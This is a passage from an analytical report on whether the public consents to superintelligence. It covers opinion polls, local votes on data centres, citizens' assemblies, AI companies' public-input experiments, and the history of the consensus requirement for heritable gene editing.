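The clearest effects of the 2026 warnings were on politicians and the industry, and they did not require the public to change its mind. Before September, Musk had stayed out of the industry's joint calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz describes legislators urging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Sanders used the researchers' statements as evidence for his bill. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter as companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because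 the letter helped to establish "common knowledge", which was also the purpose of the October 2025 statement.

Speaking up still seemed risky to some. Of the letter's first 1,134 signatories, 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names, even though the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed openly. A smaller share of anonymous signatures on later letters would suggest that the view was becoming safer to express.

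Concern about extinction has become more partisan among voters, despite the organisers' efforts to recruit from both sides. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' views hardly changed.

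Much of that gap may be recent. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, found in October 2025 that people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. In March 2026, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that they feared some technology would end the human race. In the poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. These surveys asked different questions, so they show only roughly how the gap has grown.

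It would be unfair to blame the warnings for this, because Trump had made American leadership in AI a goal of his government, which gave Democrats a reason to distrust the technology and Republicans a reason to defend it. Bannon and Beck may have kept conservatives' concern from falling, but there is no sign that they increased it. Agreement among prominent people from both parties evidently doesn't guarantee agreement among voters. Republicans were the most trusting group on AI in Gallup (2026), but their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any party.

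People are less divided over policy than over how much they fear AI. Most Republicans polled by Data for Progress supported the Sanders–Casar proposal. Engagious found that conservatives would grudgingly accept specific rules, such as requiring a way to switch AI off in a crisis, but were wary of "more regulation" as an idea. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

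### Celebrities, money and motives

A celebrity can make a serious warning look like entertainment. Trippenbach and colleagues have a similar worry about films, which have taught people to imagine an AI takeover as a story with killer robots and a hero. The Engagious participants thought of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they heard about the Hugging Face incident, but the comparison doesn't seem to have made them dismiss the danger, probably partly because the incident was real.

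Another problem is that paid presenters may not share their sponsor's fears. Hank Green, the author and YouTube star behind *SciShow*, made a paid episode with ControlAI, but wrote in a statement that The Philadelphia Inquirer printed that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. He said he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, and he had also interviewed critics of AI hype without payment. Viewers who assumed he shared ControlAI's fears and later learn otherwise may trust the next warning less.

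Opponents criticise the movement's funding. David Sacks, who led the White House's work on AI and now has his own political action committee, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Some of the movement's largest donors also invested early in Anthropic, and industry-backed political groups accuse the movement of promoting rules that would favour that company. Anthropic's large share of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* is unlikely to have eased that suspicion. The movement's critics have an interest too, since AI companies and their investors fund several of those groups.

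Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that many safety advocates are too close to the AI companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies.

Paid messages can be true, and polls from 2023 show that the public was wary of superintelligence before anyone offered fellowships to video makers, so organised funding is a poor explanation for majority opinion. It is a better reason to doubt that many videos on one subject reflect spontaneous concern, especially when the presenter does not make the sponsorship obvious.

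Sceptics have long thought that company leaders talk about the end of humanity to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon felt he had to deny that the fears in his post were a "marketing stunt". After the chief executives' declarations, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

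His challenge suggests a sensible way to judge such warnings, by what the speaker gives up. People who sign a letter their employer endorses give up very little. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, and Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei limited the sacrifice in advance, arguing in his essay that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China's allowed.

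## Local votes on data centres and citizens' assemblies on AI

People who vote on a law have to live with the result, which isn't true of people who answer a poll. No country has held a referendum on superintelligence, but in 2026 dozens of American towns voted on the data centres that AI runs on, and nearly all chose restrictions. Another alternative to polling is deliberation, in which organisers give a small group of randomly chosen people time to learn about a subject before asking what they think.

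### How Monterey Park banned data centres

Monterey Park is a city of about 61,000 people just east of Los Angeles. HMC StratCap, an Australian investment firm, wanted to build a data centre of nearly 250,000 square feet in a business park there. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that the data centre would have needed about 50 megawatts at peak and brought the city about $5 million a year in tax, or roughly $80 per resident. The developer also promised more than 200 construction jobs and a public park.

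The plan for a data centre in Monterey Park spent about two years in the city's planning process before most residents heard of it. Steven Kung, who lived some 1,300 feet from the site, found out from a social media post. He joined a group called No Data Center Monterey Park, which held teach-ins, canvassed and put up yard signs. At the council meeting that followed, nearly 80 residents had spoken by the fifth hour, according to LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*. They objected to the energy demand, the diesel backup generators and the noise of the cooling equipment. The developer replied that the generators would be strictly regulated, the cooling system would use water efficiently, and the site would be no louder than a typical commercial area. Much of the anger was about secrecy, and little was about what AI might do. The council approved a 45-day moratorium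 and told its staff to draft a ban.

The project had some local support. Many union representatives spoke for it at a February meeting, according to Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026). The developer's lawyer, James Pugh, threatened to sue and accused the council of giving in to "mob rule", Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban* reports.

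On 4 March the council unanimously put a permanent ban on the June ballot. It also extended the moratorium to January 2027 and ordered work on a separate ordinance, an approach the city attorney called "belt, suspenders and girdle" in LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*. The council had a legal reason to involve the public, because voters had approved the city's land-use plan in 2020 and only voters could amend it, according to the city's *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition* (2026). In that letter, the city told a lawyer who had suggested changes to the measure's wording that the council could not reconsider because the ballot deadline was that same day.

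The wording favoured the ban. The question in the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026) and its attached papers was whether to prohibit data centres "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health". It also mentioned electricity and water rates, but not tax revenue or jobs. It did not mention AI, and the ban covers any building that houses a large group of networked computers for remote storage or processing, including one used only to stream films.

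The developer withdrew its application before the vote and said it would not contest the measure, according to LAist's *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*. Voters were therefore no longer rejecting a specific offer of money and jobs when they approved the ban on 2 June by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (88%).

About 36% of the 32,715 voters listed in The Ballot Book's *City of Monterey Park* voted on the ban, fewer than the 16,939 people who voted on a local business tax in November 2024. But the low turnout is unlikely to have decided the result. Even if the rest had voted, at least 71% of them would have had to oppose the ban to defeat it. The slanted question may have added some support, but hardly enough to explain a margin of more than seven to one.

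Monterey Park's data centre ban lasts until the city's voters end it. Like the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, it makes public agreement a condition for going ahead. The statement left open who would have to agree, how they would express it and how large a majority would be enough, whereas lifting the ban requires a simple majority of the city's voters at the ballot box.

### Forty votes out of 41

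Monterey Park's neighbour Alhambra soon followed. *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the city council had already banned data centres and asked voters to affirm the ban. Voters affirmed it on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters across the country took the more restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests that day.

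| Measure | Number | Voters' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Yes |
| Partial ban, for instance on large data centres only | 12 | Yes |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Yes |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Yes |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Yes |
| Non-binding statement in favour of data centres | 7 | No |
| Rezoning or other steps towards a data centre | 6 | No |
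| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | No |

Six earlier local votes in 2026 went the same way as Monterey Park's, though not always by as wide a margin. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% supported a rule requiring voters to approve large tax-funded development districts.

These results do not mean that 98% of American towns would restrict data centres. Measures usually reach the ballot because a company has proposed a project nearby and residents have organised against it, and 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). National polls suggest lower opposition, of 60% to 76%. Nine of the 41 measures were also non-binding, and a court had suspended the legal effect of a ban in Emporia, Kansas, regardless of the vote's outcome.

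In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a proposed $6 billion data centre needed only 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote on the rezoning of four pieces of land, and voters rejected all four in November. Petitions elsewhere were blocked before reaching voters. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, refused about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive for a data centre.

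State politicians disagreed about how to respond. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Three Maine communities then approved six-month moratoriums of their own. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres.

The November results also suggest that the issue can affect how people vote. Inland News Today's *Data centers were on the ballot across the nation. They got crushed* (2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This seems to conflict with earlier polling that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but voters can call many issues major when asked about them one at a time. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it is weak evidence of how many people voted with superintelligence in mind.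 Voters in at least two communities, in Ohio and Oklahoma, also recalled their mayors after disputes over data centres.

### A moratorium aimed at AI itself

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. Beyond protecting neighbourhoods, they wanted to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By then, more than 100 communities had passed moratoriums.

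The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The moratorium would end only when Congress expressly lifted it and had passed laws that met these conditions:

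- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each data centre.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Draeger thought the bill was very unlikely to become law soon.

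Its community veto is more definite than the "strong public buy-in" in the statement, but it applies only to buildings. If one town refused a data centre, the company could train the same model in a town that accepted one. Accepting a data centre also would not mean consenting to whatever its owner built inside.

### What a vote against a data centre reveals about AI

Draeger also reported that 14% of people concerned about local data centres gave negative views of AI as their top concern, but Gallup, the source of the figure, did not describe it as a top concern. Gallup found in a March survey that 71% opposed a local AI data centre, and asked people for their reasons in their own words in a separate web survey in April (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

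The Washington Times (2026) lists the reasons opponents gave: the drain on resources (50%), quality of life (22%), living costs (20%), pollution (16%), economic effects (14%) and general negative views of AI (14%). These figures add up to 136%, so some opponents must have given more than one reason. The last 14% therefore includes opponents who mentioned a general dislike of AI alongside other reasons. If the two surveys reached similar people, that is about one in ten adults (0.14 × 0.71). Water and energy, both counted under resources, were each mentioned slightly more often (18%) than a general dislike of AI.

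The 14% probably understates how much AI matters to opponents, because people answering an open question give only the reasons that come to mind. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 3,200 adults how far each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their view. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. But when opponents explained their views in their own words, the most common terms were "water", "resources" and "environment". For most opponents, AI seems to be one reason among several, and rarely the first.

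The Virginia survey also asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. A rebate can make up for noise or a higher electricity bill, but it doesn't make AI safer, so people who would accept one probably don't object mainly out of fear of superintelligence. The median rebate was still high, at more than a hundred times the yearly tax per resident that Monterey Park could have expected.

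Opposition to local data centres can also grow without much change in people's views of AI, as it did between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that how much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed a data centre in the summer.

There is some evidence that opposition to data centres is partly about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards on AI. Gallup found that far fewer Americans opposed a local nuclear power plant (53%) than a data centre, which is surprising if they object only to large industrial sites. They may dislike AI, or they may expect a power plant to lower their bills and a data centre to raise them.

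So politicians should not count votes against data centres as votes against superintelligence. Enough local bans could still slow AI down, because companies need somewhere to put their computers. But the pace of AI would then depend on votes that were mostly about water and electricity.

### How deliberation works

The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. The usual procedure has five steps:

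1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the population and survey its opinions. Ideally, they also survey a control group that will not take part in the discussions.
2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views check it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator and agree on questions for experts.
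4. Experts who disagree with one another answer those questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants take the first survey again, in private, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

The control group matters because a big news story during the exercise could change everyone's opinions. If participants change their minds and the control group does not, the discussion is the likely cause.

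A citizens' assembly also begins with random selection and expert evidence, but it usually lasts longer, and its members write and vote on joint recommendations. That gives them more freedom to propose something the organisers had not thought of. It also makes it harder to measure how members' views change, and a few confident members may strongly influence the text.

Random selection doesn't make either kind of group perfectly representative, because many people decline an invitation to spend several days discussing policy. Those who accept may be more interested in the subject or more trusting of institutions. Organisers can balance the group by age, sex, region and education, but, as with opt-in polls, they can't be sure that people who accept think like those who refuse.

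### Three exercises on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends between February and April and wrote recommendations for European policy. Even a perfect random sample of 60 has a margin of error of almost 13 percentage points, so the panel was better suited to producing reasons and proposals than to estimating what share of Belgians held a view. Its timing also limited its influence, because the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on 13 March, before the panel had finished.

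Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger exercise with Meta in 2023, in which 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. By the end, majorities in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, and most accepted chatbots that remembered past conversations or seemed human, as long as users knew about it.

In 2025 the lab worked with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal on a forum about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. About 500 people in the United States and India took part. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medicine and finance, where they wanted safeguards such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it.

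None of these exercises covered whether anyone should build superintelligence. The two Stanford forums were about the design of products that companies were already selling or planned to sell. Participants could ask for an approval button, but whether the companies should stop was not on the agenda. Even a perfectly balanced discussion of how chatbots should behave can't show whether the public accepts the building of superintelligence.

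### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants did not discuss the proposals or hear from experts, so the exercise was closer to an open-ended poll than to a deliberation. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the company's own constitution. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and performed about as well.

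Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public one, but in 2024 it added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models. The public's contribution was small, and Anthropic decided how much of it to use.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and in early 2024 it announced a team to build on their work. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible responses from its models, compared their preferences with its written rules for model behaviour, and adopted only some of the changes those preferences implied. As at Anthropic, the company could ignore participants' advice on how its product should behave, and neither company asked for permission to build more capable systems.

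### Who decides, and who has to obey

Monterey Park's vote had the legal force that all of these exercises lacked. It was also fairly cheap, because the city combined it with a statewide primary and paid only the extra cost. But voters could only say yes or no to the council's wording, nobody had to hear the other side before voting, and nearly two-thirds of the city's voters did not take part. Members of a deliberative poll or assembly hear both sides and can ask questions, but organisers spend a lot on recruitment, travel and moderators to learn the views of a few dozen or a few hundred people. Everyone else remains as uninformed as before and may see no reason to accept the result.

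Whoever commissions the exercise chooses the question, as a council or petitioner does for a ballot. A company has an obvious interest in asking how to improve its product. A campaign group that ran an assembly on superintelligence would have the opposite interest, so critics would have good reason to examine its briefing and choice of experts.

Ireland has combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly selected members and a chair studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended letting parliament legislate on abortion. A parliamentary committee reviewed the proposals, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban in a binding referendum in 2018.

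A country could use the same sequence for superintelligence. An assembly could work out what the law should cover and which alternatives to offer, including mandatory standards, and the whole electorate could then decide. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Congress or the voters of individual states would have to make the final decision there. A company facing a ban in one state could move its research to another.

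## Heritable gene editing, an earlier case of waiting for public agreement

Almost ten years before the Statement on Superintelligence, the organisers of a scientific summit set two similar conditions for heritable gene editing. Scientists had to resolve the safety questions, and society had to agree broadly that its use was appropriate. Nobody defined broad agreement either, and later committees gradually replaced it with weaker requirements.

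Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of a sperm, egg or embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on to descendants. Ordinary gene therapy alters other cells, such as those in the blood or liver, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made embryo editing a practical possibility, but it sometimes cuts in the wrong place or edits only some of an embryo's cells. Laboratories can safely remove only a few cells to check for these errors, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that checking every cell would destroy the embryo.

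### The two conditions of 2015

The national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held the first international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. The twelve organisers' closing statement, published in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible" to go ahead with heritable editing until the safety and efficacy issues had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The organisers wanted society involved because edited genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay in one country.

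The words "proposed application" meant that each use needed its own consensus. Society could accept an edit that prevented a fatal blood disorder and reject one that made children taller. The 2025 statement requires public buy-in to superintelligence as a whole, which is harder to give or refuse sensibly because a single system could do almost anything.

The organisers said no proposed use yet met their criteria, pointing to unexplored safety issues, the small number of compelling cases and the many countries with bans. They cited no measure of public opinion and did not say who would decide when a consensus existed. They did ask the academies to create a permanent forum that would include patients, disabled people, faith leaders and ordinary citizens.

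### From consensus to consultation

In February 2017, the two American academies that had co-hosted the summit published a report recommending that regulators permit clinical trials for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist and one of the summit's twelve organisers, objected in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) that the academies had abandoned the consensus requirement after only fourteen months. The report still sought the public's views, but she argued that it had changed the question from whether anyone should edit embryos for reproduction at all to whether to allow enhancement as well as the prevention of disease.

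According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the German Ethics Council also saw opinion shifting, from "impermissible as long as risks have not been determined" to permissible once they were. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* points out that reports from this period still demanded "extensive and inclusive public participation". But participation only lets people give their views, whereas the 2015 condition would have let them refuse heritable editing.

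In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The news broke around the time of the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong. Many critics accused He of defying an international consensus. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang and David Baltimore, who had chaired the first summit in 2015, both quoted that summit's condition that there be broad societal consensus.

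Baltimore also chaired the Hong Kong summit, whose organisers did not repeat that condition. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they condemned He's experiment for its weak medical justification, poor design, ethical failures and secrecy. But they also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials, and expected public acceptability to vary from place to place. In *Human Genome Editing*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis pointed out that scientists were invoking societal consensus against He just as their leaders stopped asking for it. A few weeks later, the presidents of three academies called instead for a broad *scientific* consensus on how to proceed, rather than whether to.

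In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries tried to restore part of the condition. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, reports that they asked governments for a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in an open international assessment and had broad support among its own people. The proposal therefore required agreement within one nation rather than across humanity, even though edited genes would still cross borders. The pledge would be voluntary, but Eric Lander, a signatory who had also helped organise the 2015 summit, said countries could enforce it "by international opprobrium". Baltimore opposed the moratorium, calling such a ban "draconian".

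The American academies and Britain's Royal Society produced another report in 2020, which concentrated on the science. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Heritable human genome editing* accepts critics' point that science and ethics cannot be separated neatly, but says that concentrating on the science was better than squeezing the ethics into a couple of chapters.

At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers again called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said the societal debate had not concluded. But the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) lists only reasonable safety and efficacy, rigorous oversight and legal approval as minimum conditions. Legal approval is much easier to verify than consensus, but a parliament can approve something that most voters oppose.

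### What would have counted as consensus?

Consensus on heritable gene editing will almost certainly never come if it means unanimity. In *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, published by The Hastings Center, geneticist and ethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman argues that some people regard embryos as persons, so they could not accept a procedure that discards them, however safe it became. Others worry that it would harm the standing of disabled people. Even supporters would disagree about which diseases are serious enough to justify it. Chapman would still consult the public, but she expects governments, investors, scientists and well-funded groups to determine what happens.

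A majority is easier to count, but the result depends on the question. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities everywhere approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would be born with. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that an entrepreneur and an investor in the field have both cited similar Pew figures, apparently as proof of public support. But in the same survey, majorities in 16 countries and pluralities in three more considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A requirement for majority approval would therefore have been met in all 20 countries on the question about treatment, but not in 19 of them on the question about research. The American bioethicist Alta Charo, who helped organise the Hong Kong summit, asked whether advocates meant a majority, a poll or a vote, and called a global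 consensus "simply impossible".

Baylis cares most about an inclusive process in which people work through their disagreements until nobody feels the need to keep blocking a decision. She rejects both unanimity and majority rule. She cites a Navajo practice of discussing an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their case worth pressing, and a Quaker practice in which members can accept the group's direction without fully agreeing with it.

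In a reply to Chapman, Baylis cited the ban on reproductive cloning and the rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days as examples of consensus that societies had already reached. The cloning ban shows only that people can agree to forbid something. The 14-day rule is a better example because it permits research that some people consider gravely wrong. But those people never stopped objecting, so the rule is a consensus only if a consensus can leave a fairly large minority opposed.

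Her standard also gives opponents of a technology a reason to refuse to be satisfied, since that would block it, and gives its developers a reason to announce that the objections are over. Baylis accepts that someone would eventually have to "present and defend" the claim that society had reached consensus, and that any consensus would be fragile. She admitted in 2017 that she had no complete answer to how anyone would recognise it. After helping to organise the London summit, Baylis (2023) conceded in *Human Genome Editing* that consensus might be unattainable, but still thought the attempt worthwhile.

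Carolyn Neuhaus of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, doubts that consensus is a good goal. In the center's *Should We Edit the Human Germline?*, she says the summits produced something closer to a compromise, in which scientists provisionally agree to follow certain rules without agreeing on the moral questions. She also warns that public engagement designed to win acceptance is "advertising".

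### Who asked the public, and who announced the result?

Researchers have conducted many surveys, interviews and focus groups on embryo editing. DNA Dialogues, a Dutch consortium, reviewed a decade of them in 2024 and found that participants tended to be highly educated and mostly white. Many studies asked which uses people approved of but not why. For instance, someone who approves of preventing "serious disease" may or may not count deafness as one. The consortium prefers open-ended conversations and says in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* that it seeks neither unanimity nor a simple majority.

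South Africa is now consulting more formally. Its health research ethics council published guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates called for wider consultation. That consultation began with a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, which did not decide whether to permit the technique. The case shows that a demand for consultation can reverse a rule, though most of the people demanding it were specialists.

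The 2015 summit organisers said their criteria were unmet, and their successors in 2023 said the debate was unfinished. Between those summits, the requirement for societal consensus disappeared from the official texts, and no one had to justify removing it. No summit committee ever declared that society had reached consensus, or that it never would.

### The companies of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, three organisations representing the gene therapy field, including ISCT, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing. They cited doubts about safety, the limited medical need and "the absence of global ethical consensus" (ISCT, 2025). The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also proposes stronger legal bans and limits on access to equipment. The three organisations have a stake in this, since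 many of their members develop or sell ordinary gene therapies and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field.

At least three American start-ups nevertheless took up embryo editing that year. Cathy Tie, who co-founded one of them, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Such openness would correct He's secrecy, but it doesn't require asking the public's permission. Her company, Manhattan Genomics, and another, Bootstrap Bio, soon closed because of money troubles and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of editing outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

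The third company, Preventive, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to The Independent. It has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A reporter told KQED that its executives had privately mentioned an interested couple with a genetic disease. Preventive says it aims to find out whether editing can be done safely.

*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international rules in October 2026. Such rules still did not exist eleven years after the first summit.

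### How far the comparison with superintelligence holds

Strong laws restricted heritable gene editing before anyone asked for consensus. A European convention opened for signature in 1997 forbids heritable changes and binds 29 countries. In a 2014 survey of 39 countries, 25 had a legal ban and four more had one in official guidelines. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos through a clause it adds to each year's spending bill. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Most of the restraint since 2015 is probably due more to such laws and to the technical problems than to the summit's wording.

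No comparable restriction applies to superintelligence, and Congress could not copy the American clause. That clause forbids the agency to consider applications for heritable gene-editing trials, which works as a ban because nobody may run a clinical trial without the agency's permission. AI developers need no such permission to train a model. Congress would have to create a licence, as the Sanders–Casar bill would for advanced AI, before it could prevent anyone from granting one.

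AI may be easier to control than gene editing in one respect, because fewer groups would be able to break the rules. One of Preventive's founders has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and a skilled team at a single clinic could attempt it. Teams can also do part of the work abroad. One team created an embryo in New York using a related technique, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus, then transferred it to the mother in Mexico to avoid American law. The child was born there in April 2016. Training the most advanced AI takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford, though better algorithms would gradually make this less of a barrier.

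The incentives to proceed are much stronger for AI than for embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by screening their embryos. Researchers estimated in 2019 that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year might benefit from editing because all of the couple's embryos would otherwise inherit the disease. Society gave up little by waiting. Some promoters hope editing could make children more intelligent, which would increase demand, but many genes influence intelligence and experts doubt this would work. Preventive's $30 million is less than a third of what one political group backed by AI investors had raised by February 2026 to influence elections. Governments also have little military reason to edit embryos, since the children would take about twenty years to grow up, whereas President Trump has described superintelligence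 as a race that decides who wins.

Violations are hard to detect in both fields, but for different reasons. An edited embryo looks like any other, and the public learned of He's experiment only when it was too late to prevent it. At least half a dozen scientists had known of his plans or the pregnancy and kept quiet at his request. A large computing cluster is harder to hide than a laboratory dish, but an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its owner is training. Perhaps the most practical lesson of the He affair is to protect and encourage whistleblowers, which would help in both fields.

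A bad gene edit would first harm one child and then that child's descendants. Regulators could stop further attempts after the first failure, even if they could not undo it, and public condemnation and prison can deter the next scientist after a case like He's. By contrast, if the warnings about superintelligence are right, the first serious failure could harm everyone, including people in countries that had banned it, and punishment afterwards would be useless. A prohibition would therefore have to prevent the first violation, which no summit statement on gene editing did.

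The long wait over gene editing is therefore poor evidence that AI companies would wait as patiently for public agreement. What happened to the consensus condition is more instructive, because it did not depend on biology. Expert committees dropped the condition without a vote or a finding on whether it had been met, and could do so because the 2015 text gave no one the power to decide that. The phrase "strong public buy-in" has the same weakness. A law could fix it by specifying whose agreement counts, how to measure it and who certifies the result, and by keeping the prohibition in force until that agreement is certified.

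## Arguments for and against requiring public acceptance

A law that banned superintelligence until someone certified that the public agreed to it would give the public a veto over a technology. Governments license medicines, aircraft and power stations but rarely ask whether most people want them. Philosophers and legal scholars offer several reasons for treating superintelligence differently, and those reasons do not all support the same requirement.

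### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that people should be able to influence any collective decision that affects them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that democracies give the vote to people who live inside a border because neighbours used to affect one another most often and most deeply, so distance was a good guide to who needed a say. Japan affected almost nobody abroad before Commodore Perry's arrival, but modern states affect people everywhere, so Goodin concludes that foreigners should have a say in policies that significantly affect them.

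Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs:

1. Everyone whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it.
2. Building superintelligence would significantly affect everyone alive.
3. Everyone alive should therefore have a say in whether anyone builds it.

People who expect superintelligence to cure all disease and people who expect it to kill everyone can both accept the second premise. The weakness is in the first premise, as Goodin himself points out. The principle determines who should vote on an issue, but not which issues should be put to a vote. A better battery affects workers at rival firms around the world, yet hardly anyone thinks they should vote on whether to allow it. The argument therefore needs a further reason why superintelligence should be a collective decision.

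Critics also call the principle unworkable because each decision affects a different group. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that under it the principle can no longer draw boundaries between democracies, which was its original purpose. This objection matters less for superintelligence, where the affected group is everyone. No institution lets eight billion people vote, but *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* treats the principle as a standard for judging institutions rather than a design for one.

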